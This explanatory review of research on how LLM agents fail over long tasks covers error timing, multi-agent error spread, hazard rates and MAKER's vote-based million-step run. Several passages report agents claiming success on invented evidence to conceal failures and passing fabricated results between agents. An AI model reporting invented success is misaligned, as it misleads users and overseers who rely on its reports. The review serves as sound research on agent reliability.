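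In *Who&When*, human annotators attributed 21 of those 25 failures to an agent other than the orchestrator, most often the web surfer. The annotators may be right that the web surfer had made a serious mistake earlier, and nobody knows how many of these runs would have succeeded without the crash. But researchers use the collection to test programs that identify which agent caused a failure, and a program can score well on these runs by naming the web surfer, even though a filter ended them and the harness wrote the answers.

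### When does a mistake become fatal?

*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) is a larger study that also includes successful runs. It covers 1,794 runs by coding agents on 89 command-line tasks, using seven models in three harnesses, and 1,184 of the runs failed. Claude drafted the annotations for each run, and two people then read the whole log and settled every label.

Up to three moments were marked in each failed run. The decisive error, which determined the failure, came at a median of step 7. Lock-in, the point after which the agent never got back on course, came at about step 12, and the first visible sign of trouble came at about step 16. The median failed run lasted 27 steps, so the decisive error typically came about a quarter of the way through.

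In one run, a GPT-5 agent had to build a website inside a code repository. At step 2, its command to enter the repository's folder silently failed, and the agent took the lack of output as success. By step 6 it was set on working in the wrong folder, and it wrote every page of the site there. The mistake became apparent only at step 23, when the agent tried to save its work and the tool returned an error because the folder was not a repository. Printing the name of the current folder at step 3 would have revealed the problem.

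The median gap between the decisive error and lock-in, the point after which the agent did not recover, was one step. The gap varied widely, and 239 runs remained recoverable for more than ten steps. A better agent might have recovered even after lock-in.

Zhao and colleagues attribute 58 percent of decisive errors to misuse of available information, 33 percent to a lack of knowledge or skill, and the remaining 9 percent mostly to obstacles in the environment. The first figure resembles the finding that most of the 95 runs contained evidence against the error, but here "available" also covers information the agent could have looked up. The most common cause, at 31 percent, was acting on an unchecked assumption. In the website example, the current folder was not yet in the agent's context, but the agent could have looked it up. Such errors are partly a problem of hidden state, because the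 agent failed to look.

Mistakes were also common in successful runs, and 71 percent of these runs recovered from at least one error. Successful and failed runs received visible error signals about equally often (74 and 72 percent). But 92 percent of successful runs responded to at least one signal before recovery became impossible, compared with 37 percent of failed runs.

The true difference is probably smaller. A successful run never locks in, so the agent has the whole run to respond, whereas in many failed runs the first signal came after lock-in. Successful runs were probably also on easier tasks, where the right response to an error message is more obvious. Still, the result fits the study of 95 failures, and it comes from comparing successful and failed runs, which a collection of failures alone doesn't allow.

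After lock-in, only 18 percent of failed runs stopped quickly. In 24 percent, the agent mainly tried to fix the wrong problem, and these attempts made up 39 percent of all wasted steps. In 26 percent of failed runs, the agent at some point claimed success based on invented evidence. Of these inventions, 84 percent began at or after lock-in, so they usually concealed a failure that had already happened.

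An outside observer found the failures hard to spot too. Zhao and colleagues showed Claude Sonnet 4.6 the beginning of a run and asked whether the run had already locked in. Given only the task's name, the model recognised 18 percent of locked-in cases. Adding the task's main requirements raised this to 29 percent, because many errors are recognisable only to someone who knows what the task required. The model gave a warning before lock-in in fewer than 9 percent of failures.

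### Which mistake was the decisive one?

Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, use a third approach. Their annotators studied 2,518 runs in software engineering, computer use and biological data analysis and marked the first step that was wrong given what the agent knew at the time. An agent can recover from such a mistake, so the first mistake did not always cause the failure.

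Suppose the conference agent enters the wrong month at step 2 and corrects it at step 5. At step 3 it misreads 120 guests as 80 and writes the wrong number in its plan, and at step 12 it pays for a hall with 80 seats. Different studies would mark different steps as the start of the fatal error.

| Source of the label | Step it marks | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels in *Who&When* | The step whose correction would have prevented the failure | 3 or 12 |
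| Wang, Wen and colleagues | The earliest fault whose consequences reached the failure | 3 |
| Zhao and colleagues | The error that determined the failure, judged with hindsight | 3 or 12 |
| Rahman and colleagues | The earliest step that was wrong on the evidence at the time | 2 |

Hindsight can also make a reasonable step look like the decisive error. When the agent booked the hall that was free only on a Friday, it had no reason to expect a problem with the speaker, but someone who knows how the run ended could call that booking the decisive error. This may be why Rahman and colleagues found no single turning point in about 43 percent of failed runs, while Zhao and colleagues could name a decisive error in every one. The median of step 7 therefore partly results from asking annotators to choose one step.

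The studies agree that errors often begin well before anyone can see them, and that agents usually carry on as if nothing had happened. In 84 percent of the failed software and computer-use runs that Rahman and colleagues examined, the last step looked correct when judged alone. *World Model Science* (Song and Cai, 2027) compared the task state implied by an agent's log with the true state. When agents reached intermediate conclusions in one set of research questions, at least 86 percent of their actions were still valid, but the state implied by their logs scored no more than 0.14 out of 1.

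The evidence on recovery is less consistent. In Rahman and colleagues' study, agents solved the task in 30.5 percent of the runs that contained a mistake, but this rate varied greatly by type of work. Software agents overlooked 76 percent of their mistakes and still solved the task 72 percent of the time, because failing tests and error messages exposed problems that the agents had missed. Computer-use agents usually noticed their mistakes but solved only 19 percent of tasks. Rahman and colleagues attribute this to an environment that gave the agents less help in finding and confirming a fix. Differences in task difficulty could also account for part of the gap.

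Errors also came in clusters. A software agent's next step was wrong 3 percent of the time after a correct step and 40 percent of the time after a wrong one. For computer-use agents, the figures were 5 and 58 percent. Self-conditioning could contribute to this, but so could a false belief that makes several steps in a row wrong, or a difficult stretch of the task.

Language models are poor at finding where a run first went wrong. The best of six models that Rahman and colleagues tested found the exact step in 27 percent of failed software runs and 32 percent of failed computer-use runs. *TrajAudit* (2026) describes an automated tool for diagnosing coding agents. When the tool guessed wrong, it picked too late a step 81 percent of the time, by 14.5 steps on average. It found only 19 to 26 percent of errors in the first fifth of a run, but 54 to 57 percent of those near the middle. An early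 error often exists only as a sentence in a plan, and the tool tends to pick the later step that put the plan into effect. Claude marked the faults in the 95-run study, which is a reason for caution about its results. If Claude has the same bias, the true faults entered even earlier than 18 percent of the way through.

### What happens when the same task gets longer?

Researchers can find errors by studying logs, but they can't easily separate the effect of a task's length from the effect of its difficulty. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, therefore built tasks they could lengthen. Their benchmark, HORIZON, covers websites, operating systems, databases and a simulated robot, and has produced more than 3,100 runs. They define a task's length as the fewest actions needed to complete it. For example, buying headphones under $200 has a length of eight, however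 many actions the agent takes.

The researchers lengthened operating-system and database tasks mainly by inserting necessary steps, such as an extra permission check, and web and robot tasks mainly by joining several separate tasks. They tested GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 in all four areas. As tasks grew longer, success changed little at first and then dropped sharply, much earlier for web tasks than for operating-system or database tasks. Even a small extension made robot tasks much harder.

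The sharp drops in the web and robot results could have happened even if decisions didn't interfere with one another. If tasks have no effect on one another, an agent that completes a single task 60 percent of the time would complete two tasks 36 percent of the time and three tasks 22 percent of the time. The areas are also hard to compare, because adding a whole web task is a much bigger change than adding a permission check.

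HORIZON sorts failures into seven categories that can overlap, including planning errors, false assumptions and forgotten instructions. Wang, Bai and colleagues report that planning and memory failures become dominant as tasks get longer, and that planning errors often arise early. This agrees with the studies of logs, but HORIZON labels the kinds of error in a run, not the decisive step, so it can't confirm how early the fatal error occurred.

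A language model assigned most of the labels. On 40 test runs, its agreement with one human annotator was 0.84 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Two human annotators reached only 0.61 with each other. The model may have matched one person's way of using the categories, and another annotator might have produced a different breakdown.

### How do errors pass from one agent to another?

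When several agents share a task, each depends on what the others report. The simplest failure happens before any work begins. In ten of the 59 CaptainAgent runs that Wang, Wen and colleagues studied, the manager gave its experts a garbled version of the question or a different question altogether. Even if the experts then worked carefully and checked their results, they had no chance of answering the user's question.

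Invented claims spread in a similar way. They were the original fault in 39 percent of the CaptainAgent runs but only 7 percent of the Magentic-One runs. In some cases an agent passed a placeholder such as "YOUR_GOOGLE_MAPS_API_KEY" to a tool, and the tool reported success. The next agent then received a result that looked valid, with no sign that the search had never taken place. An agent flagged another agent's error in only three of the 95 runs, though runs in which another agent caught the error in time would mostly have succeeded and so be missing from the sample.

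Adding a verifier agent does not solve the problem if it sees only what the other agents saw. The annotation found incorrect verification in 44 runs. The original fault was a wrong decision in 16 of these, a fabrication in another 16, a garbled handoff in six, a misread observation in four and defective instructions in two. A verifier would need to check the source of a claim to catch a fabrication, and the user's original request to catch a garbled handoff.

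Better models may not make agents more critical of one another. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026), a position paper, reports that groups of large models agreed almost completely and corrected almost no errors, while small models stayed more independent. It suggests that stronger models write more persuasive reasons, which later agents accept. This seems to conflict with Tsui's finding that models correct mistakes more readily when the mistakes appear to be someone else's. The agents' assignments may explain the difference, since an agent that has to build on another's result has less reason to question it than one that has to find faults in it.

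*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) applies the compounding formula to agents that work on separate parts of a task, counting workers instead of steps. If five workers each have a 5 percent error rate, the team fails about 23 percent of the time, 4.5 times as often as one worker doing one part. One agent doing all five parts with the same accuracy would also fail 23 percent of the time, so in this model the added failures come from the number of parts, not from dividing them among agents. A coordinator that checks the work and catches three quarters of the errors lowers the failure rate to 6 percent.

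The paper also quotes measured failure ratios of 17.2 for teams of independent agents and 4.4 for teams with a central coordinator. The formula can't produce a ratio larger than the number of workers, so 17.2 would require at least 18 workers. If the real teams were smaller, something else must have raised the ratio, such as lost information or correlated mistakes.

### One agent or a team?

A team often uses far more computation than a single agent, so a fair comparison must give both the same budget. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) matched the total number of reasoning tokens across 260 set-ups on six benchmarks. Teams that combined central coordination with direct discussion between agents needed 6.2 times as many turns as a single agent. In teams of more than three or four agents, each agent had too few tokens left to reason well. The study's measure of how much teams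 amplify errors did not significantly predict their performance, which is another reason not to rely too heavily on ratios such as 17.2.

*PACE* (2026) reports that, in the published version of these results, a team's advantage over a single agent shrank as the single agent became more capable, and became a disadvantage once the single agent succeeded about 45 percent of the time. Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, note that teams did better on some kinds of task but lost up to 70 percent on sequential planning, where each decision depends on the ones before it.

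*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) reached a similar conclusion for questions that require combining several facts. With equal reasoning budgets, a single agent matched or beat five multi-agent designs across three model families, except when it could no longer make good use of its context. This exception matters for long tasks because the context keeps growing.

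Anchan and Sen compare a single agent, which keeps all the information but becomes less accurate as its context fills up, with a series of agents, which can each start with a fresh context but may lose information at every handoff. In their example, each ledger transaction adds 400 tokens to the context, and a single agent's error rate per transaction rises from about 1 percent at the start to 19 percent at the hundredth. The table applies their illustrative figures to agents that each handle five transactions and then pass on a summary.

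| Transactions | One agent | Series of agents, 2% lost at each handoff | Series of agents, 10% lost at each handoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 84% | 85% | 78% |
| 20 | 57% | 71% | 55% |
| 50 | 6% | 41% | 19% |
| 100 | 0.002% | 16% | 3% |

If handoffs lose little, dividing the work is already slightly better at ten transactions, but if each handoff loses 10 percent, a single agent is still ahead at 20. Studies that favour single agents tend to assume that an agent's accuracy does not fall as its context grows. If that were true, handoffs would only do harm.

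Anchan and Sen also tested the idea on a real ledger task with one model. They measured how fast the single agent's accuracy fell and how much each handoff lost, and from this predicted that a series of agents would do better beyond about ten transactions. The series did do better at 20, 50 and 100 transactions, and its success rate was within nine percentage points of the prediction each time. They didn't test fewer than 20 transactions, so they have not confirmed that a single agent does better below ten.

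## Does the risk of failure rise or fall as a run goes on?

In Anchan and Sen's ledger example, a single agent's error rate climbs from about 1 percent to 19 percent over a hundred transactions. There is reason to expect a similar rise in other long runs, because the context grows, old mistakes stay in it, and later decisions depend on more earlier ones. But an analysis of METR's data in early 2026 suggested that the hazard, or moment-to-moment risk of failure, falls as a task goes on.

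If the risk of failure falls during a run, an agent that has worked for an hour without trouble deserves more trust than one that has just started. If it rises, the last hour needs the closest checking, and it may be worth stopping halfway and starting a new run from verified work.

### The case for a falling hazard

In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, withdrew the half-life model, with its constant hazard, after seeing new fits by Gus Hamilton. Hamilton had used the Weibull curve, which adds one number, k, to the half-life formula:

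P(t) = 2^(−(t / T₅₀)^k)

When k is 1, this reduces to the half-life model. The hazard falls during the task if k is below 1 and rises if k is above 1. At a k of 0.6, for example, the hazard two hours into a task is about three quarters of what it was after one hour. Hamilton's estimates of k were below 1 for every AI model, roughly 0.6 to 0.9 for the leading ones, and about 0.37 for people. The table shows how much k changes the predictions for agents with the same 50 percent horizon.

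| Task length, compared with the 50% horizon | k = 1 (half-life) | k = 0.6 | k = 0.37 (people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| Half | 71% | 63% | 58% |
| Twice | 25% | 35% | 41% |
| Eight times | 0.4% | 9% | 22% |

For agents with the same 50 percent horizon, a lower k means more success on very long tasks and less on short ones. It also makes high reliability much harder to reach. If the 50 percent horizon is ten hours, lowering k from 1 to 0.6 cuts the 99 percent horizon from about nine minutes to about half a minute.

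Ord was convinced because k was significantly below 1 for every model. Newer models had a lower hazard throughout, but k had hardly changed. It may have stayed stable simply because all the models attempted the same tasks. In that case, k would mostly reflect how much METR's tasks differ from one another, rather than what happens to an agent during a run.

### Easy and hard tasks in one curve

Suppose a test has equal numbers of easy and hard tasks at every length. For each hour of human working time, the agent has a constant chance of failure, which is 10 percent on easy tasks and 60 percent on hard ones. The last column gives the hazard you would infer from the combined success rates, which are all the usual curve shows.

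| Task length | Easy tasks completed | Hard tasks completed | All tasks completed | Apparent risk in the last hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 90% | 40% | 65.0% | 35% |
| 2 hours | 81% | 16% | 48.5% | 25% |
| 3 hours | 73% | 6% | 39.7% | 18% |
| 4 hours | 66% | 3% | 34.1% | 14% |
| 5 hours | 59% | 1% | 30.0% | 12% |
| 6 hours | 53% | 0.4% | 26.8% | 11% |

The apparent risk falls by more than two thirds, although no task gets safer. The agent fails nearly all the hard tasks that last more than a few hours, so the longer tasks it completes are almost all easy, and the combined risk approaches the easy tasks' 10 percent.

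Mixing easy and hard tasks can even hide a rising hazard. If the hourly risk climbs from 5 to 8 percent over four hours on easy tasks, and from 60 to 75 percent on hard ones, the apparent risk across the mix still falls from about 33 to 11 percent. Ord warned of this effect in a footnote to the original half-life paper. The human curve combines people of different abilities, which may also help explain its low k.

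Following agents step by step does not remove the problem of mixing agents with different risks. In *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026) ran 84,540 trials modelled on the marshmallow test, in which a child can eat one sweet now or wait for two. Agents could claim a small reward at any of 20 steps or hold out for a larger one. About 6 percent claimed the small reward at the start and about 17 percent had done so by the end, which puts the average risk at each later step below 1 percent. This steep fall may have occurred because the agents most likely to give in left early, since the figures pool eight older models and 64 conditions, some of which told the agent to act as a child or to crave the sweet.

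The same kind of selection can make risk appear to rise. Wang and colleagues cite figures for the coding agent SWE-agent, whose success rate at editing files drops from 90.5 percent to 57.2 percent after one failed edit. The failure may have made the agent worse at editing, but edits that fail once are also harder than average.

### What repeated runs can add

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026), a separate study from the annotated coding runs of Zhao and colleagues, shows that a METR logistic curve with steepness b is compatible with every k from b upwards. The proof allows tasks to differ in difficulty by any amount but gives them all the same k. If b is below 1, falling, constant and rising hazards can all produce exactly the same curve. More data of the same kind would not help, because even a perfectly measured curve could not show which of the three is correct.

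The value of b is at most 1 whenever the 80 percent horizon is no more than a quarter of the 50 percent horizon. That ratio was 0.22 for o3 and 0.18 for GPT-5, so their curves are consistent with either a falling or a rising hazard.

Running each task more than once gives extra information. In the example of easy and hard tasks, suppose each three-hour task is run twice. Both runs succeed on 53 percent of the easy tasks and 0.4 percent of the hard ones, or 26.8 percent overall. Single runs of six-hour tasks have the same success rate because, with a constant hazard, two three-hour runs carry the same total risk as one six-hour run.

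If the hazard rises during a task, the second half of a six-hour run is riskier than the first, so one long run succeeds less often than a pair of short ones. If the hazard falls, the long run succeeds more often. In Zhao's model, the chance that two runs of a task of length t both succeed equals the success rate of single runs at length

2^(1/k) × t

This is twice the length when k is 1, 1.4 times when k is 2, and about 3.2 times when k is 0.6. An analyst can therefore find k by measuring how far apart the curves for pairs and single runs are.

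The method works only if three conditions hold. First, repeated runs of a task must be independent except that they share the task's difficulty. If a server fault spoils several runs at once, their results agree for a reason unrelated to the task, and the hazard seems to rise. Second, the mix of easy and hard tasks must be the same among long tasks as among short ones. Third, the first three hours of a six-hour task must be as hard as a three-hour task on its own, which Zhao calls the *prefix assumption*.

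The prefix assumption is doubtful because a longer task often starts with longer instructions and more files, which may make it riskier from the start. Suppose an agent completes 80 percent of 24-step tasks and 50 percent of 48-step tasks. Two different patterns of risk could produce these results. The agent may have an 80 percent chance of getting through the first 24 steps of either task and a 62.5 percent chance of getting through the next 24, so that its risk rises during the run. Or it may have about a 71 percent chance of getting through each half of the longer task, so that its risk is steady within a run but higher in longer tasks.

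Zhao proves that this problem is general. Whenever success falls with task length, one can draw a single survival curve through the final results, as if every short task were the beginning of a longer one (the prefix assumption). Final results alone can refute this assumption in unusual cases, such as when an agent does better on longer tasks. Otherwise, no statistical method can detect from them that it is false. Testing the assumption in the example requires checking whether runs of the 48-step task are still correct at step 24.

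### The same steps inside a longer task

Zhao built a task for this purpose. The prompt gives a starting number and two lists. At each step, the model multiplies the current number by the next entry in the first list, then adds the next entry in the second. All results lie between 0 and 9, so the arithmetic never gets harder. The first half of each long problem has the same starting number and list entries as the short one.

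Three experiments used Qwen3-8B, with reasoning switched on, and compared 24 steps with 48. A fourth used OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b. 24 steps were too easy for that model, so Zhao compared 48 with 96. Each experiment used 100 new problems, and Zhao ran every problem eight times at each length. The table shows how much accuracy on the shared steps fell when the task was twice as long.

| Experiment | Model | Fall in accuracy on the shared steps | 95% interval |
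|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | Qwen3-8B | 15.5 points | 10.7 to 20.1 |
| Replication, same sampling settings | Qwen3-8B | 14.0 points | 9.8 to 18.4 |
| Replication, recommended settings | Qwen3-8B | 12.8 points | 8.3 to 17.6 |
| Breakdown of causes | Qwen3-8B | 9.5 points | 5.1 to 14.1 |
| Second model | gpt-oss-20b | 31.5 points | 26.0 to 36.7 |

In the pilot, 697 of 800 short runs got the first 24 steps right, but only 573 of 800 long runs did. Accuracy on these shared steps was lower in the long version for 65 problems and higher for 17. On gpt-oss-20b, some of the drop in accuracy came from 69 long runs that gave no readable answer. Even if all 69 had been correct on the shared steps, accuracy would still have fallen by at least 22.8 points.

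Zhao preregistered all four experiments, fixing the main tests and the analysis code before seeing any results. No outside registry holds the plans, so Zhao's own records are the only evidence that they came first. Still, the effect is large, and it appeared every time in independent sets of problems.

With Qwen3-8B at its recommended settings, the longer task had a higher failure rate late in the section that both tasks shared. On steps 19 to 24, the model failed 1.8 percent of the time when the task ended at step 24 and 13.4 percent when it continued to step 48. On the first six steps, the longer task was no worse, so testing an agent by checking only the start of a long run can miss the problem.

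### Longer lists or more work?

Doubling the task makes the lists in the prompt longer and gives the model more steps to do. To separate these effects, Zhao used prompts that contained the long lists but asked for only the first half of the results. These prompts needed an extra sentence telling the model where to stop, so Zhao also tested that sentence with the short lists.

| Change to the prompt | Accuracy on shared steps, Qwen3-8B | Accuracy on shared steps, gpt-oss-20b |
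|---|---|---|
| Add the sentence | +3.3 points | −3.3 points |
| Double the length of the lists | −11.5 points | −16.9 points |
| Ask for every result, and drop the sentence | −1.3 points | −11.4 points |
| Total | −9.5 points | −31.5 points |

On Qwen3-8B, the longer lists account for the whole fall and a little more, and the small gain from the extra sentence could be due to chance. On gpt-oss-20b, the longer lists account for about 54 percent of the fall (interval 40 to 69 percent), and asking for more steps also clearly did harm. Doubling the lists added only 144 tokens to Qwen3-8B's prompt, far fewer than researchers usually associate with long-context problems. However, the model also wrote about 40 percent more when the lists were longer. It may have lost its place in the lists, or the extra reasoning may have given it more chances to make a mistake. The experiment does not separate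 these two explanations.

*On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition* (2026) reports a similar effect with separate tasks in one prompt. Models that could reliably solve each task on its own made substantially more errors when given several together. The tests included Claude Opus 5, a far stronger model than either of Zhao's. The paper attributes the errors to models behaving as if they had a fixed thinking budget, using fewer tokens on each task when there are more of them. Errors increase most on tasks that normally need long solutions.

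That explanation doesn't fit Zhao's main task very well. When the chain doubled in length, Qwen3-8B wrote more per step, going from 144 tokens to 195. In a version where no step depended on another, it wrote slightly less, going from 54 tokens to 48, and accuracy on the shared steps fell by 3.6 points. Zhao also tried to show that dependence between steps makes the effect worse, but the result was inconclusive because it changed with the scale used for measurement.

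### Did the risk rise within a run?

Comparing two points in the same runs avoids the prefix assumption. If a model's risk of failure at each step stays level or falls, its chance of getting all 48 steps right must be at least the square of its chance of getting the first 24 right. Qwen3-8B fell short of that minimum by 50 to 63 percentage points, and gpt-oss-20b fell short of the equivalent minimum for 96 steps by 13 points. So the risk rose during the run on at least some of these problems.

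The later steps were not inherently harder. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the correct value at step 24 and set the remaining 24 steps as a new task, its failure rate fell to between 1.4 and 4.6 percent for each block of six steps, about the same as in an ordinary short task. The new task also had shorter lists and left out the model's earlier reasoning, and either change could explain the improvement.

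These experiments tested two small open models, without tools, on one kind of arithmetic. The results show that the prefix assumption can fail badly even in a simple, fully visible task, but they don't measure how much it fails when an agent spends a day repairing software.

### METR's data again

Zhao also applied the repeated-run method to two public releases of METR's results, with 170 and 228 tasks. GPT-5's results had already suggested that tasks of the same length differ a lot, and this pattern is not limited to GPT-5. According to Fithian, the runs all succeeded or all failed in 83 percent of the sets of repeated runs, compared with about 60 percent expected if runs were independent.

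The next table shows how many models with a 50 percent horizon of at least 100 minutes have a 95 percent interval for k entirely above 1. A k above 1 means a rising hazard.

| Runs used | Older release | Newer release |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs of runs | 5 of 5 models | 9 of 10 |
| Only pairs started at different times | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Only tasks with measured human times | 3 of 5 | 0 of 10 |

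For Claude Opus 4.6, k is estimated at about 1.9 from all pairs, with an interval from 1.1 to 3.4. No model in any of the main analyses had an interval entirely below 1. An anonymous paper under review for ICLR 2027 also independently found values above 1 once it allowed for differences between tasks.

So METR's data no longer give much support to the idea that the hazard falls during a task. The evidence that it rises is weaker than the first row of the table suggests. In the newer release, that evidence disappears when the analysis is limited to tasks that people completed while being timed. It also depends on the prefix assumption, which failed in Zhao's experiments in the direction that makes the hazard appear to rise. The data may reflect risk that grows within each run, or tasks that become disproportionately harder as they get longer.

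### Mistakes that lead to unfamiliar situations

Research on imitation learning gives a theoretical reason to expect the risk of failure to rise during a run. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) studies programs that learn to copy an expert, for example in a driving game. An expert who stays on the road provides no examples of getting back onto it. When the learner drifts off, it sees views that were missing from its training, so it is more likely to make another mistake and drift further.

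Suppose a learner imitating an expert makes a mistake with probability ε in the situations the expert meets. Ross and Bagnell proved that the learner can make as many as T²ε mistakes over T steps, rather than the roughly Tε one might expect, because an early mistake can spoil every step after it. There are T chances to make the first mistake, and each can lead to as many as T more. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) point out in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that some problems do show this quadratic growth.

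If an agent has a 0.1 percent chance of error at each step, and errors are independent, it will make an average of 0.1 mistakes in a 100-step task. If the first mistake causes every later step to fail, the average rises to about five, and the theoretical limit is ten. Doubling the task to 200 steps doubles the average for independent errors but quadruples the limit.

Like self-conditioning, this effect begins only after the first mistake, so it does not make a perfect run less likely. It matters when a task gives partial credit or when the agent has to recover from a mistake.

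The bound assumes that the learner trained only on the expert's behaviour, and it describes the worst case, in which recovery may be impossible. According to Ross and colleagues, mistakes grow only in proportion to T if the learner has a low error rate in the situations its own actions lead to, and if an expert taking over after a mistake could recover within a few steps. Their training method, DAgger, works towards the first condition by letting the learner act, asking the expert what to do in the situations it reaches, and adding those answers to the training data.

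Later theory made the quadratic bound look less inevitable, even for pure copying. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) analysed learners trained with the logarithmic loss, the usual training objective for language models. If the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, and the learner uses one set of parameters for every step, the learner's shortfall in performance grows at most linearly with task length. If the total reward for a task also stays fixed, the shortfall need not grow at all. If the expert acts partly at random, quadratic growth is still unavoidable in some cases. The results also assume that the learner can represent the expert's behaviour, and they measure training data in complete demonstrations of the length in question, so they don't imply that a model trained on short tasks will cope with long ones.

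LLM agents only partly meet the assumptions behind the quadratic bound. Models learn a lot by imitating human-written text, which contains few examples of an agent recovering from its own odd mistakes. The self-conditioning in Sinha and colleagues' running-sum experiment looks like the effect Ross and Bagnell described. But developers now also train models with reinforcement learning on the models' own runs, which exposes them to situations their own actions created. In the running-sum experiment, earlier errors did not affect the Qwen3 models when reasoning was switched on.

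Recovery also depends on the environment. A coding agent can often undo a bad edit when a test fails, but an agent that has sent a wrong payment may be unable to get it back. The quadratic bound is therefore best used as a warning about tasks where mistakes are hard to reverse, not as a forecast of how often an agent will fail.

### What short tasks can predict

If a long task contains a short one, an agent's success rate on the long task can't exceed its success rate on the short one, provided the extra length never makes the shared steps easier. For example, an agent that completes a task 70 percent of the time will complete a larger job that begins with that task at most 70 percent of the time. The assumption is usually reasonable, though a longer task could occasionally help, for instance by including instructions that make the early steps clearer.

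Squaring the success rate on a short task is a much less safe way to estimate success on a task twice as long. In Zhao's pilot, Qwen3-8B completed the 24-step task 87 percent of the time, and squaring that gives about 76 percent for 48 steps. But only 72 percent of the 48-step runs were still correct at the halfway point, already below the estimate for the full run.

Within the range of task lengths that a test covers, the fitted curves give reasonable estimates of average success on similar tasks. The further a prediction goes beyond that range, the more it depends on which curve is used. Ord notes that the Weibull curve gives a 99 percent horizon one twentieth as long as METR's logistic curve does, even though the logistic fits the data only slightly better. Neither curve is good enough evidence to promise 99 percent reliability.

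Progress on short tasks is also a poor guide to progress on long ones. Fithian estimates that going from a three-minute to a 30-minute horizon is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Experts estimated 29 percent of the human times in METR's suite, which adds uncertainty to any curve fitted to them.

Final results cannot show whether an agent that has worked well for an hour has become more or less likely to fail. To find out, testers would need to record at fixed points whether each run is still correct, using long and short tasks that start in the same way. This need not take many problems. When Zhao used only half of the problems at each length, the fall in accuracy was still detectable in all 200 random splits of one experiment's data and in 76 percent of the splits of another's. Without such a comparison, a company that wants to give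 an agent eight-hour tasks should test it on tasks of that length.

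## Can a reliable long task be built from unreliable steps?

In November 2025, a system called MAKER made 1,048,575 moves without a mistake, using a model that gets about one move in 450 wrong. At that error rate, an attempt without checking would have an even chance of making a mistake within about 315 moves.

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson et al., 2025) tested MAKER on the Towers of Hanoi. The puzzle starts with 20 disks of different sizes stacked on one of three pegs. The player must move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 moves. According to *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), an account by Cognizant, whose lab built MAKER, reasoning models in an earlier study failed completely beyond about eight disks, which take 255 moves.

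### How MAKER works

MAKER makes separate calls to the model for every move. Each call includes the rules, the current position of the disks, the previous move and a fixed strategy. The strategy is to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move did not involve it, and otherwise to make the only legal move that leaves it in place. The model replies with a move and the resulting position, which MAKER passes to the next call. Calls don't include any earlier history, so the context never grows and old mistakes can't make new ones more likely.

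MAKER discards any reply that is longer than 750 tokens or breaks the required format, and requests a new one. It discards badly formatted replies, even though a program could often repair them, because they are more likely to contain a wrong move. In the experiment, replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly one time in ten.

MAKER treats the remaining replies as votes and accepts the first answer to get k votes ahead of every other answer. With k = 3, three replies are enough if they all match. If one of them disagrees, MAKER needs at least five.

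Suppose each reply is correct with probability p, independently of the others, and all the wrong replies give the same wrong answer, which is the hardest case for voting. If the correct answer wins after w wrong votes, it has w + k votes, and that sequence has probability p^(w+k) × (1 − p)^w. Swapping right and wrong gives a sequence in which the wrong answer wins, with probability p^w × (1 − p)^(w+k). The correct win is (p/(1 − p))^k times as likely as its mirror image, whatever w is. The chance that the vote picks the correct move is therefore

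p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

The arithmetic is the same as in the Tiger problem, with votes in place of reports about the tiger. Raising the result to the power 1,048,575 gives the chance of a run with no errors.

| Accuracy of one reply | No voting | Lead of 2 | Lead of 3 | Lead of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | almost 0 | almost 0 | 34% | 98.9% |
| 99.8% | almost 0 | 1.5% | 99.2% | over 99.99% |

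At 99 percent accuracy, requiring a lead one vote larger makes a wrong decision about 99 times less likely, so a lead of four can support a task about 99 times as long as a lead of three. The lead MAKER needs therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves, and the total computation grows slightly faster than the number of moves. An agent that repairs a fixed share of its errors can't extend the length of its tasks as easily.

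Voting works best when each call produces a single move. At an error rate of 0.22 percent per move, a call that had to produce 1,000 moves would get them all right 11 percent of the time. The other replies would go wrong in many different places, so few of them would match, and MAKER would need far more calls to reach a decision.

### What did it cost?

Before the full run, Meyerson and colleagues measured how often nine models chose the wrong move from sampled positions. They then calculated the lead each model would need for a 95 percent chance of solving the whole puzzle, and how much that would cost. The table shows the results for five of the models.

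| Model | Wrong moves | Lead needed | Projected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20B | 3.6% | 6 | $1,700 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.22% | 3 | $3,500 |
| o3-mini | 0.18% | 3 | $9,400 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 35.7% | 29 | $41,900 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.4% | 12 | $71,200 |

GPT-4.1 nano has the lowest price per token of the four proprietary models, but it would need about 100 calls per move. The open model gpt-oss-20B had the lowest projected cost, but Meyerson and colleagues chose GPT-4.1 mini for the full run because its hosting service was more dependable. GPT-4.1 mini needed about three calls per move, at roughly a tenth of a cent each.

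These projections assume that separate replies rarely make the same mistake. When GPT-4.1 mini answered the same 10,000 positions twice, it got none of them wrong both times. This supports the assumption but doesn't prove it, because there could still be up to about 3 in 10,000 positions that the model always gets wrong. At that rate, a million-move puzzle would contain about 300 moves that voting could not fix.

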